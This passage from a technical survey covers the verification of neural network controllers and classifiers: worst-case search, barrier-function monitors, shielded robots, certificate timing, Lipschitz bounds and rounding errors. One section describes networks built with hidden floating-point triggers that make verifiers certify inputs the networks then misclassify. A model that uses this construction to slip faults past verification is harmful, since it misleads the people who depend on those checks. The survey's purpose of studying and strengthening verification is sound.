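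The system can enforce the performance property directly, without a fallback of this kind, because it has access to the recent delays and its previous window. If all recent delays are above 0.75, it uses the smaller of the new window and the previous one. If they are all below 0.25, it uses the larger. This takes two comparisons and guarantees the property at every decision without a proof. Training with certificates may still be worthwhile, because a network that has learned the rule can adapt its other decisions to it.

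### Searching for bad network conditions

Even a certificate at every step would not bound how badly a whole connection could perform, which is the operator's main question. Suppose delay errors lower the window by 1% at each of 50 decisions, and Cubic continues each time from the lowered value. The window could then shrink by up to 39% without any decision violating the robustness property. In practice, the shorter queue would change later readings and probably prompt a correction, but proving this requires a model of the network.

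*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* concludes that formal verification is impractical for this purpose. A proof about throughput would have to model the neural network together with the operating system's packet timing, acknowledgements, queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips. The paper also criticizes Canopy for relying on constraints that don't carry over from congestion control to other network tasks.

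The first objection is convincing for whole connections, and Yang and colleagues largely agree. They write that their method does not support properties of sequences of actions, and that modeling the environment generally requires strong assumptions. But the objection does not apply to a single decision, because *C3* then needs only the network's weights and the current readings. The second objection is weaker, because the method accepts any property that links a range of inputs to a range of outputs, although somebody still has to find a useful property for each task.

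The alternative that the paper proposes, ReGuard, searches for bad network conditions by running the real controller on an emulated link. Low throughput alone would be a poor target, since the search could simply cut off the link. ReGuard instead looks for conditions under which another controller does much better. For a sequence of network conditions $e$, the gap is

$$R(e)=J(\text{best reference controller};\,e)-J(\text{learned controller};\,e)$$

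where $J$ is the total reward. For congestion control, the references are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older standard algorithm. A second reinforcement learning program changes the link's bandwidth, loss and delay step by step to make the gap as large as possible.

The learned controller in this test was Sage, which reads 69 inputs and makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. In one case, a fast link with occasional packet loss, its throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Across all the conditions the search found, Sage fell short of the best reference by 64% on average, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traces. The gap was 41% under conditions drawn at random, so bad conditions for Sage are evidently common within the allowed range, and random testing finds serious failures here, unlike in image classification.

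The paper describes the result as a certified lower bound on the worst gap. Up to measurement noise,

$$\text{gap found}\;\le\;\text{true worst gap}\;\le\;\text{gap found}+\varepsilon+\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the search fell short of the largest gap it could have found, and $\delta$ allows for an imperfect choice of reference controller. The left-hand inequality holds for any test, including a random one. The right-hand one would bound the operator's risk only if $\varepsilon$ were known. An appendix to an earlier version of *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* says that the theorem is not a claim that any particular learning algorithm meets this assumption. ReGuard can therefore prove that Sage performs at least this badly in some conditions, but not that it never performs worse.

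### Repairing the controller with rules

ReGuard also uses the failures it finds to correct the controller. It compares Sage's decisions with those of the reference that did better, and labels each risky situation "back off" or "push harder". It then learns rules that recognize these situations from the current inputs, for example by checking whether the loss rate is above the 95th percentile of ordinary traffic. When a rule applies, ReGuard moves Sage's output by a small fixed step in the direction given by the label, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

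An operator can read the rules and check whether they make sense. The rules for Park, a learned program that distributes jobs among servers, revealed a simple fault. In one sequence of jobs, Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle.

Checking the rules took less than a millisecond. Sage used 41% of its 10 milliseconds alone and 48–50% with the rules. The rules removed 80% of the gap in the conditions that ReGuard had found and a third of the small gap on ordinary traces. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions, instead of adding the rules, made its gap on ordinary traces up to about 15 times as large.

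The researchers then repeated the search against the protected controller and learned new rules from each new set of failures. The average gap fell from 64% to 15%, then to 3.8%, where it stayed in the third round. The drop is encouraging, but each figure comes from a new search that may have missed larger gaps.

Retraining worked better in tests by Chen and colleagues, who also searched for difficult bandwidth patterns. Orca's bandwidth use was 95.6% on random patterns but 85.5% on one designed against it. After retraining with such patterns mixed in, Orca reached 91.7% on that pattern, compared with about 87% for Canopy. Orca's bandwidth use on ordinary traces barely changed, although its queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds on one set.

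On this pattern, training on difficult examples worked better than training with certificates. The comparison slightly favours the retrained controller, because the pattern was a weakness of the original Orca and a new search might find a different one. The pattern is also outside the scope of Canopy's certificates, which allow for errors in the delay readings but not for changes in the link's capacity.

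An operator could combine the two approaches, using certificates for measurement errors and rules for difficult network conditions, but the rules can invalidate the certificates. A small error in the measured delay may switch a rule on or off, which changes the controller's output by the rule's full step. In a controller like Orca's, any step larger than about 0.007 would change the window by more than 1% and violate the robustness property. The operator would therefore have to recalculate the certificate with the rules included.

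## Spacecraft and robots: verifying only the states just ahead

The motion of a satellite follows known equations, so a monitor can predict it a few seconds ahead, which isn't possible for an internet link. This allows a compromise between certifying the network for every state before deployment and certifying it for one input at a time. While the system runs, the monitor calculates which states the system could reach within a short horizon and verifies the network only for those.

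Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, count grid points to argue for verifying only the states just ahead. At 100 points along each axis, checking every state of a satellite described by six numbers takes $100^6$, or a trillion, points, whereas checking a single path takes about 100. This comparison overstates the saving, because nobody knows the exact path in advance. The monitor has to cover every path the satellite might take, and those paths fill a six-dimensional region. If the region spans a tenth of each axis, it contains a million grid points, a millionth of the full grid, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

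### A number that must not fall below zero

The certificate in this case is a control barrier function, which assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state $x$ of the system. It has to meet three conditions. $B$ is at least zero at every state where the system may start, and it is negative at every unsafe state. The third condition limits how fast $B$ may fall as the system moves:

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha(B)\qquad\text{wherever } B\ge 0$$

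Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. When $B$ reaches zero it cannot fall further, so a system that starts with $B\ge0$ never enters an unsafe state. For a robot driving towards a wall, $B$ could be the distance to a safety line in front of the wall. With $\alpha(B)=B$, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the line, but only up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away.

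The states with $B\ge0$ form a control invariant set, like the one a formula produced in the cruise control proof. Here $B$ is a neural network, which can describe more complicated sets, but training does not guarantee that $B$ meets the three conditions.

### Checking the satellite's next few seconds

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another in orbit and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, and the controller sets a new thrust every 0.1 seconds. The monitor needs only the limits on the thrust, not access to the controller.

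The monitor starts from the satellite's current state and adds, one time step at a time, every state that any permitted thrust could lead to. These states form a cone that widens into the future. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe up to the horizon whatever the controller does, and the check ends.

If the cone contains an unsafe state, safety depends on the barrier function. $B$ is positive at the current state and negative at the unsafe one, so the monitor repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a point where $B=0$. It then records which ReLUs are active at that point. With this pattern fixed, $B$ is linear, so the third condition reduces to linear inequalities that are quick to check. In the two-unit network from the first section, $y=2x_2$ wherever both units are active. If $y$ were the barrier function, the condition would require only that $x_2$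 not be falling in that region when $y=0$.

The search then moves to the neighbouring regions, whose patterns differ in one ReLU, and checks those that overlap the cone. Extra conditions apply at the borders because the slope jumps where a ReLU switches. If any region fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller, and keeps its warning on for the rest of the run.

The satellite keeps moving during the check. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if every check finishes within one observation interval $\varepsilon$ and the cone extends $2\varepsilon+h$ into the future. One interval covers the wait for the result of this check, another covers the wait for the next result, and $h$ is the time left for the fail-safe to act. If the interval is 0.1 seconds and the cone extends 4 seconds ahead, the fail-safe has 3.8 seconds to act.

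It is unclear how the monitor checks the third condition, which depends on the thrust that the controller will choose, because the monitor treats the controller as a black box. If it checks only that some permitted thrust would meet the condition, a pass shows that the satellite can stay safe but doesn't guarantee that the controller will keep it safe.

### Warnings and running times

Henzinger and colleagues also tried to verify the same barrier functions over the whole state space before deployment, using *SEEV* (2024), an exact method for ReLU barrier functions. The monitor ran on 323 simulated approaches from random starting states.

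| Barrier network | Offline result | Runs with a warning, 4 s horizon | Runs with a warning, 20 s horizon | Average time per check, 20 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 | none after 2 hours | 5 | 164 | 4.0 ms without a warning, 7.8 ms with one |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 | 4.4 ms without a warning, 8.9 ms with one |

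(For the eight-layer network, the runs with and without a warning add up to only 306 at the longer horizon, so one of the counts is probably wrong.)

The monitor is most useful for the eight-layer network, which the offline method could not prove valid or invalid. The offline method showed in only six seconds that the 16-layer network was invalid, so an engineer would have known this before launch. Yet with the 4-second horizon, even the invalid network caused warnings in only five runs, so a faulty certificate can still be valid in most of the states a satellite visits.

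A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, but the satellite may not be heading there. If we ignore orbital forces, a horizon five times as long makes the far end of the cone 25 times as wide in each position coordinate and five times as wide in each velocity coordinate, so its volume grows by a factor of about two million. With the 20-second horizon, more than half of the runs with the two larger networks would have triggered the fail-safe, many of them perhaps needlessly. The experiments count warnings but don't test whether a fail-safe would have worked. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may come too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the certified set.

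All the reported averages are below 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the soundness proof requires every check to finish on time, which can't be inferred from an average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports both average and worst-case times for a module that decides when a trusted controller should take over a mobile robot. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, nearly 150 times as long. With the same ratio, a satellite check that averages 4 milliseconds could take 600 milliseconds. The robot's module can tolerate the variation because most of its work is done at design time.

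Proofs over the whole state space are also getting faster. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend bound propagation from a network's output to its slope, which the third condition requires. They verified six barrier functions over their whole domains in between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes. One had layers of 128, 256 and 128 units and took 145 seconds, while a general-purpose logic solver ran out of time on it. The method might not work on the eight-layer satellite network, which is a different system, but one tool's failure to return a result in two hours does not show that a full proof is infeasible.

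All these methods need a model of how the system moves. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do without one by monitoring how $B$ changes while the system runs. In their version, $B$ is high in unsafe states, and a valid $B$ must not rise on average. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when $B$ rises and shrinks when it falls. If the alarm sounds at a score of 20, a valid $B$ causes a false alarm in at most one run in 20. The monitor needs only 0.43 milliseconds per step, but it detects rises in $B$ only after they happen. If the score grew by 10% at every step, the alarm would sound after 32 steps, and the system might already be unsafe by then.

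### A robot with a small module that can be verified

A short horizon does not help if the network is too large for any verifier. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, therefore split the robot's model in two. A large controller processes the camera image and the instruction. In one version, this controller is a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters, which turns images and text into robot actions. The controller passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The safety module also receives simple sensor readings, such as 11 laser distance measurements, and chooses the action.

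The safety rules refer only to these sensors. For example, if the three central distances are all below 0.2 metres, the robot must not drive forward. The verifier checks the small module for every list of numbers the controller could send, so the certificate holds even if the controller misinterprets the scene.

Verification happens once, before deployment, and divides the module's inputs into a certified region and the rest. The robot carries out any action chosen for an input in the certified region. For other inputs, a shield checks the action against the rules and replaces it only if the action breaks one. This interferes less than the fallback considered for congestion control, which would take over whenever a certificate failed.

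Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* why it is worth limiting which actions the shield checks. A shield that checked every action increased computation by a factor of 31 to 40 but replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. In the same work, five controllers had no collisions in 100 trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five.

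The split model produced these results in simulation:

| Task | Certified share | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
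| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any task. The shield had little effect on performance except for the vision-language-action model, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points. An indoor run lasts at most 500 steps, so the shield replaced fewer than six actions in a typical full-length run, but that was apparently enough to make many runs fail. Of the two indoor versions, the custom controller had the smaller certified share but needed about a tenth as many replacements, because the shield acts only when the robot enters the uncertified region and chooses an unsafe action there.

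The certificate is statistical. The verifier tests 3,500 random points in each piece of the input space and accepts the piece if none breaks a rule. This is meant to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The 2024 system followed this step with a sound verifier, but the 2026 paper reports only the sampling.

On a physical robot, 27.8% of runs without the shield ended in a collision, while none of the 18 runs with it did. The success rate was 61.1% either way. By the rule for clean runs, 18 clean runs are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. For this robot, the verifier tested 100 points per piece. Corsi and colleagues again give a limit of 0.5%, now with 97.6% confidence, but at that confidence 100 clean points in a piece support a limit of about 3.7%.

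None of the large controller is verified, including its perception, its understanding of language and its choice of goal. A robot that misunderstands an instruction can still drive safely to the wrong place. The method can also enforce only rules that can be stated in terms of the simple sensors' readings, which excludes rules such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

Even the rules about distances have gaps. The laser readings are 18 degrees apart, so a chair leg straight ahead may shorten only the central one, but the rule against driving forward requires three short readings. If the laser gets no reading in some direction, the software treats that direction as clear for 3 metres. If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only actions, so the shield has none to choose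 from.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) removes the need for a shield during operation. It uses failed offline proofs to find where the controller needs correcting, builds the corrections into the controller, and verifies it again.

### Certificates that expire

A certificate calculated during operation is useful only if it is ready in time. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) combined a precalculated error limit, further sampling during flight and a backup controller for a simulated racing drone. Each control step lasted 100 milliseconds, but the full calculation averaged 125.6 milliseconds, even on a workstation with a graphics card.

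*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) treats such delays as part of the safety problem. Suppose a new certificate takes 20 milliseconds to calculate and the current one expires in 19. The replacement will arrive a millisecond too late, but a system that checks only whether the current certificate is valid will not detect the problem.

Malik's method converts the safety margin into time. Let $m$ be the margin, such as the distance to a limit, and let $\alpha(s)$ be the fastest rate at which it can shrink when its size is $s$. The certificate then remains valid for at least

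$$\Phi=\int_0^m\frac{ds}{\alpha(s)}$$

A margin of 2 metres that shrinks by at most 4 metres per second lasts at least half a second. For a valid barrier function with $\alpha(B)=B$, the integral is infinite, so the certificate never expires. An engineer derives the formula for $\Phi$ in advance, and the running system only evaluates it.

Let $L$ be the longest time between starting a calculation and using its result, and let $\Delta t$ be the sampling period. The system starts a new calculation when it measures $\Phi\le L+2\Delta t$. It accepts the new certificate only if that certificate will last longer than $\Delta t$. If $\Phi\le\Delta t$ at any sample, a terminal controller takes over.

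With $L=20$ and $\Delta t=5$ milliseconds, the calculation has to start when 30 milliseconds or less remain. Suppose the current certificate expires at 32 milliseconds:

| Time | Validity left | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 32 ms | nothing yet |
| 5 ms | 27 ms | starts the calculation |
| 10–20 ms | 22–12 ms | waits |
| 25 ms | 7 ms | switches to the new certificate if it is ready and acceptable |
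| 30 ms | 2 ms | otherwise hands over to the terminal controller |

The threshold includes two sampling periods because the system measures $\Phi$ only every 5 milliseconds. The remaining validity may have dropped to just above 25 milliseconds by the time the system starts the calculation. After another 20 milliseconds, more than 5 milliseconds remain, enough to reach the next sample.

The designer must prove before deployment that the terminal controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, whatever state the system is in when the controller takes over. The proof assumes that the switch is instantaneous.

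Malik demonstrates the method on a car that follows another. The margin $m$ is the gap minus 5.55 metres, and the formula is

$$\Phi=\frac{\sqrt{16+16m}-4}{8}$$

A margin of about 12 centimetres gives a validity of 30 milliseconds. But the formula overestimates the validity when the gap is closing quickly. At a margin of 1 metre, it gives 207 milliseconds, and the paper allows the gap to close at up to 5.66 metres per second. If the lead car then brakes at full force while the follower accelerates, the margin is gone after 159 milliseconds. Malik assumes the controller keeps the closing speed within a limit that falls as the margin shrinks. To stay within this limit, a car already at it would have to reduce its closing speed by 8 metres per second every second, but its brakes can provide only 6. The cars would not collide at once, because the certificate expires well before the gap shrinks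 to the minimum of 3 metres.

In simulation, the method caused no safety violations, while two schedulers that used only the current gap did. Evaluating the formula took 2 microseconds on a small processor, compared with 121 for a method that simulates the cars' motion ahead of time. But in most tested settings the car never needed a new certificate, and the terminal controller never took over, so the tests hardly covered late certificates. Malik leaves bounds from neural networks to future work.

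Some certificates take much longer to replace. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) collects violations during operation and uses them to retrain both the controller and its certificate. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a certificate that a new obstacle has made invalid. They change the certificate, and if necessary the controller, only in a box around the obstacle, then verify that the system stays safe when it enters or leaves the box. The repair took tens of seconds on average and reduced the controller's reward by 16.2%. It was 17.3 times as fast as retraining from scratch in the cases where retraining worked.

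Unlike a car or a ground robot, a satellite in orbit cannot stop for tens of seconds to wait for a new certificate. Its terminal controller would need a path that avoids the obstacle until the repair is finished.

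## Certificates on real machines: rounding errors and unmodelled threats

A designer who knows in advance how fast a network's outputs can change can certify each decision with a single forward pass. Let the class scores form a vector, and suppose that moving the input by a distance $s$ never moves this vector by more than $Ls$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If the highest score is ahead of the second by a gap $g$, no perturbation shorter than

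$$R=\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the predicted class. With a gap of 0.9 and $L=1$, the safe radius is 0.64.

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, where the gap closes fastest because the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount. A move of length $m$ in that direction closes the gap by $\sqrt2\,m$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $g$ and $L$ alone.

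For a single output with a fixed threshold, the $\sqrt2$ disappears. The two-unit network from the first section has $L=2$, and at the readings $(1,\,0.5)$ its output of 1 is 0.3 above the required 0.7, so the safe radius is $0.3/2=0.15$. The corners of the box with half-width 0.1 are 0.141 from its centre, so the whole box lies within the safe radius. This proves that the requirement holds throughout the box, which plain interval propagation could not do.

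### Calculating L or building it in

A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of $W$, its largest singular value. Adding constants doesn't change the difference, and ReLU never enlarges it, so the product of all the layers' norms is a valid $L$. In the two-unit network, both layers have a norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2.

In a deep network the product is usually much too large, because it is calculated as if the difference reached every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. If the product is 1,000 times the true value, the certified radius shrinks by the same factor, from 0.64 to 0.00064 in the example above.

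Loose bounds on the layers' norms make this worse. A simple upper bound on a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, but for a layer of 128 units this can be $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$ times too high. Over eight such layers, the combined error could reach a factor of 270 million.

A common alternative, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until it settles on the direction of greatest stretch. If it stops early, it gives the stretch of only one vector, which may be less than the greatest, just as perturbation testing may miss the true worst case. Brau and colleagues warn that an $L$ that is too small makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop at any point. It multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm, and repeats this several times.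 It then sums the squares of the entries and takes the matching root. After 12 rounds, the factor of 11.3 falls to 1.0006. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) needed between 3 seconds and just over 3 minutes per network for this calculation, which a designer does only once.

Even a precise $L$ gives a small certified radius if the network really is very sensitive. On one small photograph, Brau and colleagues measured a gap of 10.2 for an ordinary 56-layer classifier, but moving the image by a distance of about 0.07 closed it. On the same image, a network built to have $L=1$ had a certified radius of 0.24.

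To build such a network, the designer can use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Adding a penalty for non-orthogonal weights during training gets close but guarantees nothing. A stricter method trains a free matrix $\theta$ and calculates the weights from it with a formula such as the Cayley transform:

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^{\mathsf T}$$

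The result is orthogonal for any $\theta$. After training, the designer stores $W$ and discards $\theta$, so a forward pass through an ordinary fully connected layer takes no longer than usual. Training also has to reward large gaps, because a network with $L=1$ and tiny gaps gets valid but useless certificates.

The method does not work for standard transformers, which underlie language models and many robot controllers. Their attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so no finite $L$ holds for all inputs. According to Brau and colleagues, modified versions with a finite $L$ exist, but nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

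### The device computes a different function

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a device stores each number with limited precision, typically in the 32-bit format, which has 24 significant binary digits. The next number after $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$ in this format is 2 larger, so adding 1 gives $2^{24}$ again. The sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

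The order of addition matters too. Adding 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, then $-2^{24}$ gives 512. If $2^{24}$ comes first, the device rounds away each 1 as it adds it, and the result is 0. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can change with the software, the hardware and even the number of inputs in a batch.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a unit that calculates a sum like those above. The result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, not on the image, and it switches the rest of the network between correct and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

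They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. The verifiers included beta-CROWN, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, and DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds much like CROWN's. A configuration failed if it certified any of the images, because the network can misclassify them all on some device.

| Hidden trigger | Tested environments that set it off | Verifier configurations that failed |
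|---|---|---|
| Precision of the arithmetic | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In total, verification was wrong in 26 of 40 cases. The easy trigger needs only a small change on the device. With the same library and graphics processor, the network classified nearly every digit correctly in batches of ten but got nearly all of them wrong when it processed one image at a time.

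The hardest trigger is the sum of 512 ones, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$ (with $2^{53}$ in the 64-bit version). A verifier that adds in the usual order gets an exact result at every step, so its interval contains only 512. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that some devices can produce by adding in a different order.

The failure rate applies to networks designed to deceive, so it provides little evidence of how often an honestly trained network violates its certificate. None of the eight environments set off the hardest trigger, but a proof meant to hold on any device would still have to cover it. The practical danger is that a supplier who knows the customer's hardware could hide a fault that the customer's verifier will miss.

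Interval propagation is sound again if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the device. This is realistic for a controller that runs on one processor core. On a graphics processor, the order can vary, so the designer would first have to make it constant. *TAO* (2025) reports that this slows the computation and takes engineering effort.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the gap

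Murray instead bounds the rounding error for any order of addition. It was unclear whether Lipschitz certificates needed this guarantee, since their bounds are usually loose enough that rounding might never matter.

Murray showed that rounding errors can make certificates false by attacking a certifier whose code Murray and two colleagues had earlier proved correct for exact arithmetic. For ordinary 32-bit networks, the certifier approved inputs that had a differently classified neighbour inside the certified radius, but these radii were far too small to matter in practice. The certifier failed at normal radii on networks with deliberately chosen constants. These networks add a number between one and four million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.06 apart, so finer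 detail is lost. Murray found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 test images on three such networks.

The repaired certificate requires, for every rival class,

$$\hat g-L_g\,\varepsilon-(E_{\text{ctr}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gap the device calculates, and $L_g$ is a Lipschitz constant for the exact gap, so it already includes the $\sqrt2$. $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the observed input, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at any other input within $\varepsilon$. The proof needs both bounds because rounding makes the device's output jump, so that output has no useful Lipschitz constant. The proof goes from the device's gap to the exact gap at the observed input, then to the exact gap at the perturbed input, and finally to the device's gap there.

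The error bounds build up layer by layer. If $D_\ell$ bounds the rounding error after layer $\ell$, then

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell\,D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly larger than the layer's norm and carries the earlier error forward. The term $\beta_\ell$ is the new error, which grows with the size of the numbers entering the layer and with $nu$, where $n$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative error of one operation. For 3,072 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, $nu=3072/2^{24}$, or about 0.02%. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 150%, which is too large for the method to certify anything.

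The size of the correction relative to $L_g\varepsilon$ depends mainly on the ratio of the input vector's length to $\varepsilon$, because rounding error grows with the input and $L_g\varepsilon$ grows with the perturbation. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, the ratio was 35 and the correction averaged 0.08 times $L_g\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ratio was 207 and the correction averaged 1.09 times $L_g\varepsilon$. If the gap is 0.9, $L_g=\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, then $L_g\varepsilon$ is 0.71, which leaves 0.19 for the correction. The certificate holds if the correction is 0.08 times $L_g\varepsilon$, or 0.06, but fails if it is 1.09 times $L_g\varepsilon$, or 0.77.

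The table gives the certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and certified) of three 32-bit networks.

| Images | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements | Time per image, without measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 1.95 ms |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.82 ms |
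| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.68 ms |

The correction barely reduces certified accuracy on the first two sets but removes more than half of it on the third. Much of that loss occurs because the bound is conservative. Before deployment, an engineer can tighten the bounds by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how large its internal values are and how far the two versions differ. This recovers more than half the loss on CIFAR-10. If the device itself uses 64-bit arithmetic, the correction removes no certificates, but the weights need twice the memory.

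Rounding errors affect bound propagation more. When Murray ran a version of DeepPoly that accounts for most of them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. This version of DeepPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, including the runs with measurements. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier used for the power-flow networks, does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

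The problem is probably minor for a small controller. In the pedestrian network's second layer, each sum has 64 products, so $nu$ is about four millionths. Unless the network's weights are extreme, rounding could change the robot's choice only when two headings have almost identical bounds.

Murray's experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes hardware routines that merge several operations into one. Phones, drones and other small devices often use 16-bit or coarser numbers to save energy, and the method does not yet give a useful bound at that precision. Within its scope, though, the correction is a proved limit, unlike the clean-image error in the cruise control study, which came from a dataset.

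### What a valid certificate leaves open

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate may be weak evidence that a model is secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that calling it a guarantee encourages users to neglect other precautions.

Their first objection is that an attacker may have altered an input before the system certifies it. An image moved far enough into the wrong class can have a large certified radius, so a certificate doesn't show whether the input is clean or manipulated. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and chooses one fixed class with probability 0.75. With randomized smoothing and two classes, every input would get a certified radius of $0.67\sigma$, however inaccurate the classifier was.

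The objection fails if the attacker is limited to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, because a certificate of that radius also covers the clean input, so the attack has not changed the network's decision. Cullen and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is about whether a defender can ever know $\varepsilon$, since the mathematics does not prevent an attacker from exceeding it.

A related objection is that the perturbation set may have the wrong shape. An attacker may care only that no single pixel changes visibly, but a ball allows only very small changes when every pixel changes at once. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the radius of 0.141 covers an equal change to all 3,072 values only up to about two thirds of one brightness step. A standard 8-bit image can't store a change smaller than one full step, so changing every value by one step falls outside the certified set.

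Shifts and rotations fit even less well. If a digit drawn as a white vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels change from black to white and 20 from white to black. A person would hardly notice, but the Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$, or 21 times the certified radius of 0.3. Other attacks, such as planting a backdoor during training or copying the model through repeated queries, don't perturb the input at all.

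Cullen and colleagues also point out that publishing a certificate helps the attacker. If a service returns a radius of 0.64 with its answer, the attacker can skip all smaller distances and start searching there. The attacker can also compare radii to guess which inputs might be easiest to attack. The researchers recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy offers less protection against someone who has the weights and can calculate the radius themselves. In either case the guarantee still holds inside the radius, so the attacker saves effort but gains no new way to succeed there.

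### The case for a narrow guarantee

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certified robustness to perturbations of limited length is a minimum requirement in security-critical uses. A classifier that changes its answer after an invisible change to a few pixels is unlikely to be safe against stickers, shadows or a tilted camera. Failing certification is a good reason not to deploy a network, although a certificate doesn't prove that the network is safe against those other changes.

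The same paper argues that certification ends the cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a better attack. This is right for the stated perturbation set, because a sound certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the cycle continues for perturbations outside the set.

Cullen and colleagues concede that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They argue, however, that users will probably relax when they hear "guaranteed", and that the people who build certificates share responsibility for this. That is a reasonable criticism of how researchers describe certificates, but it doesn't weaken the proofs. A description such as "no error of up to 0.1 metres in either coordinate can lower this heading's score below 0.6, in 32-bit arithmetic on this processor" is hard to mistake for general security.

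Certified bounds also match real threats more closely for some systems in this field than for image classifiers. A manufacturer can specify a radar's position error in metres, and a box in metres describes that error directly. An attacker who controls the radar signal can cause larger errors than the specification allows, so the certificate protects against noise but not the attacker.

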